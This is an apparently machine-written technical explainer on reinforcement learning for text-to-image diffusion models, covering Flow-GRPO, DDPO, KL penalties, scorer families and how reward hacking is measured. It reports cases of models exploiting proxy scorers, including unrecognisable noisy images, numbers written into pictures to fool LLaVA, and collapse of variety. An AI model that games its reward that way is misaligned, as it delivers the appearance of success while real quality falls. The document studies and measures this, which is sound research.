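# Reward hacking and instability in reinforcement learning for image diffusion models

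## How is an image diffusion model trained by reinforcement learning?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture of what a written prompt describes, removing the noise a little at a time. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of captioned images, a stage called pretraining. This teaches the model to imitate those images, which doesn't always produce pictures that people like or that follow the prompt. For example, a pretrained model may draw three giraffes when the prompt asks for four, or misspell the words on a sign. Many developers therefore add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model makes images, an automatic scorer rates them, and training shifts the model towards making images that score well.

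The score is a proxy reward, a number that training maximises in place of what people want. In reward hacking, also called over-optimisation, the proxy reward rises while true quality, fidelity to the prompt or diversity falls. In training instability, training becomes erratic and the proxy reward itself stalls or crashes. Both problems matter more now that reinforcement learning for image models is used outside research. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on a full-scale commercial image model. The model's rating rose from 1115 to 1193 in a public arena where users vote between anonymous pairs of images. Research has also grown quickly. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers that build on a single method from 2025, Flow-GRPO.

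### From noise to image

Most current image generators learn by flow matching, a variant of the original diffusion recipe that takes its name from *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022). Training starts with a finished picture $x_0$ and an array of random numbers of the same size, $\epsilon$, drawn from a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution, and blends the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

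At $t=0$ the blend is the clean picture and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. In between, it travels along a straight line at a constant rate, and the direction of travel, $\epsilon - x_0$, is the velocity. The network receives the blend, the noise level $t$ and the prompt $c$, and outputs its own estimate of the velocity, $v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Training minimises the average squared error over many pictures, noise draws and noise levels:

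$$\mathbb{E}\,\| v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (\epsilon - x_0) \|^2$$

This is ordinary regression, as *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) presents it. The right answer is known for every training example because the trainer chose both the picture and the noise. In most systems the arrays are latents, compressed codes that a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end.

To make a new picture, the generator starts from fresh noise at $t=1$ and moves to $t=0$ in steps of size $h$, each time subtracting $h$ times the predicted velocity: $x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$. Suppose one number in the array starts at −0.4 and should end at 0.8. Its velocity is −1.2, and four steps of size 0.25 take it through −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.8. In practice, many different pairs of picture and noise pass through the same blend, so the network can at best predict the average of their velocities. That average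 changes along the way, so the paths bend, though less than those of older diffusion models. *StocBench* (2026) explains that fewer steps give an accurate result because the paths bend less. The full sequence of intermediate noisy images, from pure noise to finished picture, is called the denoising trajectory.

The procedure just described is an ODE sampler, named after the ordinary differential equation it solves. The starting noise determines the picture. An SDE (stochastic differential equation) sampler adds fresh random noise at every step and removes correspondingly more of the old noise, so the same starting noise can lead to many different pictures. According to *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026), the two samplers produce the same distribution of finished images when the network is perfect and the steps are infinitely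 small, but they follow different trajectories, and numerical errors affect them differently.

### The missing probability

Reinforcement learning usually treats the scorer as a black box that takes an image and returns a number. The standard method is then the policy gradient, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This requires calculating the probability the model gave to an output and how that probability changes with the model's weights. The calculation is easy for a language model, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

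Nobody can calculate the probability that a diffusion model generates a particular image, because it is an integral over the countless trajectories that could have produced that image. However, the probability of each individual step can be calculated. In the original kind of diffusion model, and in any SDE sampler, the next noisy image is drawn from a Gaussian whose centre $\mu_\theta$ the network determines and whose width the sampler fixes in advance. Up to a constant, the log-probability of one step is therefore minus the squared distance between the drawn image and the centre, divided by twice the variance.

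Two groups working independently in 2023 built on this. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, called their method DDPO, for denoising diffusion policy optimisation. They described denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism for a sequence of choices. The state at each point is the prompt, the noise level and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The policy, meaning the rule that picks actions, is the diffusion model itself. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the scorer rates the finished picture. The gradient of the expected reward then becomes an average, over sampled trajectories, of

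$$r(x_0,c)\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)$$

where $r$ is the score. Every term is computable. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, proved under mild continuity conditions that this expression equals the true gradient for the finished image. So the recorded trajectory gives a correct answer on average, and any trouble with it has to come from the noise in a finite sample, or from what practitioners add on top.

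Black and colleagues compared DDPO with an older method, reward-weighted regression, which keeps only the finished images and repeats the pretraining loss on them, giving more weight to those with high scores. That loss is only a bound on the image's log-probability, so the method lacks a firm justification as reinforcement learning. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, with rewards for small files, large files and attractive images, DDPO reached higher scores for the same number of calls to the scorer. Each round used 256 images of 50 denoising steps, or 12,800 recorded steps. One version of DDPO updated the weights once per round and then discarded the images. The slightly better version made four updates from the same images, using an importance ratio to correct for changes in the model since it generated them. Flow-GRPO also uses this ratio.

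DPOK used the same decision process and added a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Fan and colleagues penalised the sum of the drifts at the individual steps, which they showed is an upper bound on the drift in the finished images. They could not penalise the drift in the finished images directly because that again requires the missing probability. In one test, Stable Diffusion v1.5 was given the prompt "Four roses" and tended to produce pictures of whiskey, because a brand has that name. After training on that prompt with ImageReward, a scorer built from human ratings, the model drew flowers, and its average score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Training on 104 prompts at once raised the score less, from 0.22 to 0.55, while a separate aesthetic score stayed about the same.

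The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* still presents denoising as a decision process with a single reward at the end.

### One Flow-GRPO update

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to flow-matching models. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is an algorithm from language-model training. Its predecessor, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), normally trains a second network to estimate the expected score. GRPO replaces that network with the average score of a group of outputs for the same prompt (*Advantage Weighted Matching*, 2025). *DanceGRPO* (2025), a parallel method, also combines DDPO's decision process with group averages, and extends it to video.

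An update begins with a prompt, for which the current model generates a group of images; Liu and colleagues used 24. An image generated during training in order to be scored is a rollout. The ordinary ODE sampler will not do here. It gives no usable step probabilities, since each noisy image has exactly one successor, and it offers too little variety. *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) makes the same point about exploration: reinforcement learning needs several different attempts at one prompt in order to compare them. Flow-GRPO therefore converts the sampler. In the notation above, its step is

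$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon\right] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z, \qquad \hat\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$$

Here $z$ is fresh noise, $\sigma_t$ sets its strength, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise in $x_t$ as estimated from the predicted velocity. Substituting the true velocity $\epsilon - x_0$ gives exactly $\epsilon$. The sampler adds new noise and compensates by removing more of the estimated old noise. Every term except the last is fixed once $x_t$ is known, so the step is a Gaussian with a computable mean.

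If the noise is too weak, the rollouts resemble one another and the reward climbs slowly, but too much noise ruins the images, so every score is zero and training fails. Liu and colleagues also made training more than four times faster by cutting the number of denoising steps from 40 to 10, while keeping 40 for ordinary use. They saw no difference between the SDE and ODE images at 40 steps, but at 10 steps the SDE images showed colour drift and blurred detail. The scorer therefore rates rougher images than any user will see, but the method still works because it needs only the ranking of images within each group.

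Next the scorer rates each finished image, and the trainer converts the scores into advantages. An advantage measures how much better an image scored than the others made for the same prompt. To calculate it, the trainer subtracts the group's mean score from the image's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four images score 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the mean is 0.4. The differences from it are 0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, their squares average 0.09, and the standard deviation is 0.3.

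| Image | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.5 | +1.67 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.00 |

Training will make image A more likely and the other three less likely, D most of all. Subtracting a baseline like this makes the updates less erratic, because a prompt on which every image scores well no longer pushes the model towards all of them. Dividing by the standard deviation is more debatable. Scores of 0.409, 0.403, 0.403 and 0.401 would have given exactly the same advantages, although differences that small may just be quirks of the scorer. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the division. Xu and colleagues keep it but first discard any prompt whose best and worst images score nearly alike.

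The image's single advantage then applies to every step of its trajectory. With 24 images and 10 steps there are 240 recorded steps for one prompt, and for each of them the trainer computes an importance ratio:

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

The ratio's numerator is the probability of the recorded step under the current model, and its denominator is the probability of the same step under the model that made the rollout. The two models are identical before the first weight update, so the ratio starts at 1. Both probabilities come from Gaussians of equal width, so the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the current model's Gaussian is centred closer to the recorded next image than the old model's was. Training therefore moves the predicted step towards the random draws that occurred in high-scoring images and away from those that occurred in low-scoring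 ones.

Left alone, several updates on the same rollouts could carry the model a long way on thin evidence. Clipping, a rule taken from PPO, is meant to prevent this by ignoring any further gain once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. For each step the trainer maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage, $\delta$ is half the width of the band, and the clip function replaces any value outside the band with the nearest edge. Suppose the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. If a step of image A reaches a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped product is 2.5 and the clipped one 2.0. The smaller value wins, and since it no longer depends on the weights, the step stops pulling. For image D the push is downwards, and it stops once the ratio falls below 0.8. If D's ratio has instead risen to 1.5, the smaller value is the unclipped −1.5, so training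 can still correct the mistake. Diffusion models call for an unusually tight band. Black and colleagues settled on 0.0001 either side of 1, very small by the standards of other reinforcement learning, and later work found that clipping often fails to restrain the updates at all.

The last part of the objective is the KL penalty, which measures how far the model being trained has drifted from a reference model, here the frozen pretrained one. The reference model is different from the "old" model in the importance ratio, which is the version that generated the current batch and which the trainer keeps replacing. For Gaussian steps, the penalty at each step is exactly the squared difference between the trained and reference models' velocities, $\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$, times a factor that depends on the noise level and the step size. The trainer multiplies the penalty by a small coefficient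 (0.04 or 0.01 in Flow-GRPO, depending on the task), subtracts it from the clipped term, averages over all steps and images, and updates the model's weights to increase the result. It then repeats the process with new prompts. With the penalty in place, Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a test of object counts, colours and positions from 63% to 95%. The model did as well on that test when trained without the penalty, but its images deteriorated.

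### What the scorers measure

The usual rewards fall into two families. Rewards in the first family use a fixed rule to check specific facts about the picture. GenEval, for example, has prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes". An object detector identifies the objects in the picture and their colours, and a program compares them with the request. For counting, Flow-GRPO's reward is $1 - |N_{\text{drawn}} - N_{\text{asked}}|/N_{\text{asked}}$, so a picture with three giraffes instead of four earns 0.75. For prompts about colour or position, a picture earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or position. Another reward in this family is text-reading accuracy, often called the OCR (optical character recognition) reward. Software reads the words in the picture and counts the single-character edits needed to turn them into the requested words.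 If the request was HELLO and the picture shows HELO, one edit is needed for five requested characters, so the score is 0.8. Neither reward measures the quality of the picture in other respects.

The other family predicts human taste. PickScore was trained on a large set of human choices between two images made for the same prompt, and gives one score for both visual quality and fit to the prompt. ImageReward and the several versions of HPS, the Human Preference Score, also learned from people's judgements of generated images. As Xu and colleagues describe, such scorers learn through a ranking loss that converts the difference between two images' scores into the probability that people will prefer one to the other. A one-point gap corresponds to a 73% chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring image, and equal scores correspond to a 50% chance for each. The LAION aesthetics predictor,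 an older scorer, rates the image without using the prompt. It is a linear model trained on 176,000 human ratings, and it takes its input from CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a common numerical space. CLIP can also serve as a reward by itself, as a measure of how well image and prompt match.

Newer systems use a vision-language model, a chatbot-like model that accepts images, as the scorer. In an early version from 2023, Black and colleagues had one model describe the picture in words and used the similarity between that description and the prompt as the reward. Xu and colleagues fine-tune such models to give a mark from 1 to 5, then average the possible marks, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. They use separate scorers for fit to the prompt, aesthetics and portraits, and normalise each scorer's results within the group before adding them, so that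 no scorer dominates just because its numbers are larger.

### Guidance in training

One common sampling technique complicates all this. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) strengthens the influence of the prompt by running the network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without, and combining the two predictions:

$$\tilde v = w\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c) + (1-w)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$$

Older models apply the same formula to predicted noise instead of velocity. With a guidance weight $w$ of 5, the value that Black and colleagues used, the result is five times the prompted prediction minus four times the unprompted one, which exaggerates the prompt's effect. This usually improves images a good deal but doubles the computation. The scorer then rates images made with the combined prediction, and it is not obvious whether training should adjust that combination or only the prompted prediction.

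The evidence conflicts on whether to use guidance in sampling and training. Black and colleagues found that when they trained only the prompted half, performance fell off quickly after the first round. They suspected that the fixed guidance weight no longer suited the changed model, and they fixed the problem by using the combined prediction in training as well. Xu and colleagues, with a much larger and newer model, found that guidance in both sampling and training made the images collapse into incoherence. Without guidance in either, the scores climbed steadily, but the model lost its command of artistic styles and could no longer depict well-known people, a plain case of reward hacking. They settled on guiding the rollouts and training the prompted half alone. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dropped guidance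 altogether and still raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.95. It would be rash to draw a general rule from any of these experiments, because they differ in model, reward and algorithm. Black and colleagues demonstrated the effect with reward-weighted regression, not DDPO, and the comparison by Xu and colleagues rests more on sample images than on measurements. The results do suggest that a seemingly minor sampling choice can decide whether training is stable.

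### What training keeps

Every method must run the denoising steps to produce an image for the scorer. The methods differ in what they do with the intermediate noisy images afterwards.

DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO are trajectory-based methods. They store the noisy images that the sampler passes through and train on the probability of each recorded step. The sampler's steps must be random, because under an ODE sampler the Gaussian distribution over the next image shrinks to a single point and the importance ratio is undefined. The whole trajectory must also stay in memory until the update.

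Forward-process methods, such as DiffusionNFT and Advantage Weighted Matching (both from 2025), discard the sampling path. They keep the finished image $x_0$ and its score, blend the image with new noise using the same formula as in pretraining, and train on the velocity error at the resulting $x_t$, which the sampler may never have visited. They replace the exact probability of each step, explicitly or implicitly, with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable stand-in for the probability of the finished image that reduces to a weighted average of the velocity error. Choi and colleagues point out that such a method works with any sampler, including a fast deterministic one. DDPO outperformed an earlier method of this kind, reward-weighted regression, in 2023, but the newer versions also learn from the images that scored badly.

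## What does reward hacking look like in images, and how is it measured?

During reward hacking, the proxy reward climbs just as it would in a successful run, so a developer who watches only the training curve may mistake hacking for success. Training instability shows up on that curve as a stall or a crash.

Training that fails because the sampler adds too much noise is a case of instability. Liu and colleagues found another when they compared Flow-GRPO with online DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on the best and worst image in each group. Online DPO training could collapse if they set its main parameter too low, which ties the model less strongly to a reference model.

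Reward hacking can lead to instability because the model trains on its own images. Black and colleagues suspected such a loop in their guidance experiment, where each update made the images worse and the worse images then damaged the next round of training. The problem there began with a sampling setting rather than a flawed scorer, but images damaged by reward hacking could start the same loop. Loss of variety may also harm training. If all 24 images in a group are nearly identical, their scores differ only by quirks of the scorer, and Flow-GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales those differences up into advantages of the usual size. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. Reward hacking doesn't always end in a crash, since a ruined image can keep scoring well indefinitely.

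### Early cases

Black and colleagues reported two cases in 2023. In one, they rewarded the model for images with large file sizes after JPEG compression. Fine noise and sharp edges compress badly, so the model added more of both until its pictures of animals became unrecognisable noise. The scorer measured file size correctly, but the reward had no term for whether the picture still showed an animal.

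In the other case, the scorer made a mistake. The prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the reward depended on how LLaVA, a vision-language model, described the picture. The diffusion model began writing the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA treated the text as evidence of what the picture contained. Researchers call exploiting this known weakness a typographic attack.

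It is not always clear what counts as hacking. When Black and colleagues trained on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", nearly all the images shifted towards a cartoon style, although style was not part of the reward. They suggested that pictures of animals doing human things may mostly be cartoons in the pretraining data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. In either case, the change makes the images worse only for users who wanted photographs.

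Black and colleagues knew of no general remedy for reward hacking. For their sample images, they manually chose the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate. This is a sensible way to get a usable model, but the samples show each method at its best and don't show how soon the decline began.

Later that year Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, described the loss of variety. Their method, DRaFT, passes the scorer's gradient back through the denoising steps instead of using reinforcement learning. When they trained on the LAION aesthetic score, the images at first improved and then collapsed into very similar high-scoring pictures. They tried two ways of restoring variety. Randomly disabling parts of the scorer during training made no difference, even at a rate of 95%. Rewarding differences between the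 images in a batch made them more varied but lowered the aesthetic score and gave overly stylised pictures.

Clark and colleagues concluded that reward hacking points to faults in the scorers. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, disagreed, and argued that collapse would follow from any scorer. Their argument is short. Training maximises the average score of the images that the model generates for a prompt, and

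$$\int p(x_0\mid c)\,r(x_0,c)\,dx_0 \;\le\; \max_{x_0} r(x_0,c)$$

The average score is highest when the model generates only the highest-scoring images for each prompt. If a single image has the highest score for a prompt, the ideal model under this objective generates that image every time. Disabling parts of the scorer doesn't change this, because the resulting scorer also has a highest-scoring image.

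The proof assumes a model that can represent any distribution and that trains all the way to the maximum, which no real run does. It also applies less strongly to a rule-based reward such as GenEval, because many different pictures of four giraffes get full marks. Still, it shows a problem that more accurate scoring alone cannot solve, because a scorer that rates one image at a time gives no credit for variety.

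### Flow-GRPO with and without the KL penalty

The clearest measured example comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without the KL penalty. They measured success at each task on that task's test prompts. To check for damage, they generated images for DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the training tasks, and scored them with the LAION aesthetics predictor, ImageReward, PickScore, DeQA and UnifiedReward. DeQA is a vision-language model that rates images for technical flaws such as distortions and damaged texture, and UnifiedReward is a newer model of human preference.

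| Training | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
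| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

Both GenEval runs reach 0.95, so the task score does not distinguish them. Without the penalty, DeQA falls from 4.07 to 2.77, ImageReward falls from 0.87 to 0.44, and the other three scores also fall. With the penalty, DeQA hardly changes and ImageReward rises to 1.03. The model can therefore learn to count and position objects correctly without this damage.

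Text rendering follows the same pattern in a milder form. Without the penalty, text accuracy is 0.93 instead of 0.92, but image quality falls considerably, with DeQA dropping to 3.66 and ImageReward to 0.58. With the penalty, both scores stay at or above about where they started.

In the PickScore runs, by contrast, none of the five scores falls below the original model's, with or without the penalty, and the aesthetic score is higher without it. But without the penalty, the images converged on one style, and different random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting noise) gave nearly identical results. Liu and colleagues found this convergence, which the table does not show, by looking at the images. They suspected that the quality scores had not dropped because they overlap with PickScore.

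Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues occasionally saw reward hacking on certain prompts. The aesthetic score also fell slightly in both the GenEval run and the text run.

### Held-out metrics

The five quality scores in the GenEval and text runs are held-out metrics, meaning that training does not use them. Some papers call such a metric a gold score. Held-out metrics are meant to distinguish real improvements, which should raise them too, from tricks that work on one scorer but should fail on others. In an early check of this kind, Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward and found that the LAION aesthetic score dropped for one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", within 25,000 calls to the scorer.

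Later work uses more metrics. *GARDO* (2025), which proposes a remedy for reward hacking, trains on GenEval or text accuracy and checks the result with five other scorers, including HPSv3 and CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its prompt. Each scorer has its own biases, so a drop in several scores at once is better evidence of reward hacking than a drop in one.

Reward hacking also occurs in image models that don't use denoising. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same divergence in Janus-Pro-1B, which builds an image token by token, as a language model builds text. Training on an object detector's score raised that score, while held-out preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores fell.

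A held-out metric helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the proxy. Jena and colleagues point out that the popular scorers PickScore, HPS and the LAION aesthetics predictor all start from CLIP and adapt it to different collections of human ratings. If CLIP's encoding of a picture misses some flaw, all three are likely to miss it. Scorers trained on people's choices between generated images may also have learned the same biases from those choices. When Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and tested on PickScore, they called the result only an approximate measure of over-optimisation.

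For the PickScore runs in the table, one of the five columns is PickScore itself on new prompts, which tests only whether the gain carries over to other prompts. Three of the others also measure beauty or human preference. DeQA, which measures technical flaws, is the least related in purpose, but it would not penalize a model for producing the same sharp, clean picture for every seed. A high held-out score is therefore weaker evidence than a low one. Related metrics reward many of the same qualities as the proxy, so a rise may reflect only that overlap, while a fall despite it is alarming.

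### Measuring variety

To detect collapse, one has to compare several images made for the same prompt. A common method passes each image through a vision network that turns it into a list of numbers, $e_i$, and averages the distance between every pair. *GARDO* uses the cosine distance over a group of $G$ images:

$$\text{Div} = \underset{i,j\in[1,G],\ i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\left(1-\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{|e_i|\,|e_j|}\right)$$

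If all the images are identical, the result is 0. The Vendi score also measures diversity, by estimating how many clearly different pictures a set contains, so 32 copies of one picture score 1 and 32 completely unrelated pictures score 32.

In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) applied both measures to the public Flow-GRPO model trained on GenEval with the KL penalty, using 32 images for each of 398 prompts. The original model's images counted as 4.86 different pictures per prompt at the guidance weight that Flow-GRPO started from, and as 4.28 at a higher guidance weight. After reinforcement learning, the figure was 3.08. The average cosine distance was 0.21, compared with 0.29 for the original model at the higher guidance weight. Even with the KL penalty, training noticeably reduced variety, while the aesthetic score stayed at about 5.4.

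Some of that loss could be harmless, because a model that stops making wrong pictures will make fewer kinds of picture. Bhatnagar therefore repeated the comparison with correct images only, eight from each model, on the 202 prompts where both had enough. The count was 2.61 for the original model and 2.19 after training. This loss of variety is smaller, but it still matters to a user who wants several pictures to choose from.

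Older measures of diversity compare generated images with a reference collection. Jena and colleagues object that these measures also penalise a change of style, which may be the purpose of the training. They propose a spectral distance, which compares how widely the model's images spread before and after training and ignores any overall shift between the two sets.

### Comparing models at equal reward

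All these measures can mislead if one model has trained further than the other. A method that learns slowly will look safer after 1,000 updates because it has changed the model less. A fair comparison measures how much quality or variety remains once both models have reached the same proxy reward.

The Flow-GRPO runs allow this comparison, since the GenEval models trained with and without the KL penalty both score 0.95. The learning curves show that the run with the penalty took longer to reach that score but still produced good images when it did. Black and colleagues repeated a suggestion from research on language models that a KL penalty may do no more than stopping training early. In these runs, however, stopping the unpenalised run early would have preserved image quality only by giving up some of the reward. The comparison is limited because 0.95 is close to the maximum score. Once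 a run reaches the maximum, training can keep changing the model while the score stays flat, so two models with equal scores there may have undergone quite different amounts of training.

Jena and colleagues vary the strength of each remedy, plot reward against diversity, and compare the resulting curves instead of single points. They prefer a remedy if it keeps more diversity at the same reward, or more reward at the same diversity. This is thorough but takes a lot of compute. They generated more than 149,600 images for each combination of model and scorer, and every new strength of the KL penalty required a separate training run of 32 GPU-hours.

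### Human judgement and best-of-N

Asking people is the most direct test, but it is slow, and the result depends on which images they are shown. Someone who rates one picture at a time can spot a distorted hand but can't know that every other seed gives the same picture. Jena and colleagues asked participants in their user study about variety as well as quality, and participants preferred images from the researchers' own remedy to those from plain DRaFT for both.

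In November 2026 Bhatnagar used human labels to measure how much of the gain from reinforcement learning is possible without training. The alternative is best-of-N sampling, which generates N images with the original model and keeps the one a picker selects. It changes no weights, so the model keeps its style and variety, but each delivered image takes about N times as much compute.

The comparison used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the same public Flow-GRPO model, and 398 new prompts in the style of GenEval. An image counted as correct only if it passed two automatic checks. One applies GenEval's rules to objects found by a detector, and the other uses a vision-language model to answer questions about the image. A single image was correct for 41.2% of prompts with the original model and 68.0% after reinforcement learning. Best-of-16 with the original model, using another vision-language model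 to pick the image, reached 58.8%, which is about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning.

Much of the shortfall came from picking the wrong images. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of prompts. A perfect picker, which always finds a correct image if one exists, would have needed only about 7.5 images per prompt to match one image from the trained model. The number was similar for a model trained with DiffusionNFT (5.2) and for an adapted version of another model, FLUX.1-dev (6.4). On the prompts where both could be used, GenEval's own reward was worse at picking than the vision-language model (43.2% against 46.0%), even though Flow-GRPO had trained on that reward.

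Human labellers found a smaller gap between best-of-16 and the trained model than the judges did. Three labellers, who did not know which model had made each image, rated best-of-16 correct for 70.4% of prompts and the trained model correct for 75.9%, a gap of 5.5 points. On the same images, the two judges' combined results showed a gap of 10.1 points, almost twice as large. A second human check, on new images and with the analysis fixed beforehand, gave 71.1% and 77.6%.

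The human labels also show why the automatic judges went wrong. The detector judge resembles the reward used in training. It accepted 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct best-of-16 images, so it exaggerated the benefit of training. The vision-language judge resembles the picker. It accepted 34.7% of the wrong best-of-16 images but only 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images, so it understated the benefit. Depending on which of these related metrics a researcher had chosen, reinforcement learning would have looked either clearly better than best-of-16 or no better.

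The average combines very different results for different kinds of prompt. About a fifth of the prompts asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another. Among eight images from the original model, a person found a correct one for only 52% of these prompts, whereas a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. On the remaining prompts, about three images from the original model matched one from the trained model. The labellers saw the original model's images one after another, which may have favoured it somewhat, but the gap on position prompts is far too wide for that to explain. Reinforcement learning had taught the model something useful about layout, but on other prompts it mostly saved generating a few extra images.

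On prompts that asked for specific numbers of two kinds of object, such as three books and four bottles, best-of-16 was ahead by 18 points according to the labellers. This may be because the training prompts had asked for a count of only one kind of object.

The original model could not solve a few prompts in a practical number of attempts. With up to 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the original did not, and the original solved 3 that the trained model did not. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved half of those 20. Training also saves compute under heavy use. Every 1,000 GPU-hours of training are offset after about 134,000 prompts that would otherwise need best-of-16.

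Bhatnagar also tested the public Flow-GRPO model trained on GenEval without the KL penalty. This model and the version with the penalty had both scored 0.95 on GenEval, but on the new prompts a single image was correct 58.1% of the time without the penalty and 68.5% with it. Best-of-16 from the original model did as well as the version without the penalty. That version made worse-looking pictures and was also less accurate at the kind of task its reward was supposed to measure. The two trained models may also differ in other ways, such as length of training, so the experiment cannot show that the penalty caused the difference.

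## Why are image reward models easy to exploit, and do better ones help?

A reward model can score almost every image correctly and still ruin the diffusion model trained with it, if it overrates a few images that the diffusion model can generate. This follows from the training objective and would happen even with a flawless training algorithm.

### What a perfect optimiser does with a flawed score

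Most of the methods described so far maximise the average score minus a KL penalty. For a single prompt, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give this objective in its general form:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a finished image, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's distribution over images, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution. Rearranging the terms shows that the objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $p$ and

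$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is $p^*$. It makes the same images as the reference model, but multiplies the probability of each by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

Now write the score as the image's true quality $q$ plus the scorer's error $e$. The factor splits in two:

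$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{q(x)/\beta}\,e^{e(x)/\beta}$$

This would be the model that people want if not for the last term, which makes a point of overrating raise an image's probability exactly as much as a point of real quality.

Suppose that for one prompt 90% of the reference model's images are ordinary, 9% are excellent and 1% have garish colours that the scorer happens to like. The scorer gives them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, while their true quality is 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The ideal solution, rounded, looks like this:

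| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Excellent | Garish | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 0.86 | 0.22 |

At $\beta=0.2$, training improves true quality somewhat, because the share of excellent images rises more than the share of garish ones. At 0.1, the score is much higher, but true quality is lower than before training. At 0.05, about five in six images are garish, even though the scorer correctly ranks the 99% of original images that are not garish. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only garish images remain, which is the collapse that Jena and colleagues predicted.

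*GARDO* formally defines reward hacking as a case where a model that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference model. By that definition, the row for 0.2 does not count as reward hacking, even though garish images have become six times as common. Real runs also stop well short of the ideal solution, so $\beta$ alone is not enough to predict the damage. A larger $\beta$ limits both the harm and the benefit, and the alternative is to use a scorer with smaller errors.

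### Where the scorers go wrong

Reward models learn from a finite set of images, and optimisation pushes the diffusion model towards images that were rare in that set. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that the score for such images depends mostly on surface features that accompanied quality in the training set, such as strong contrast.

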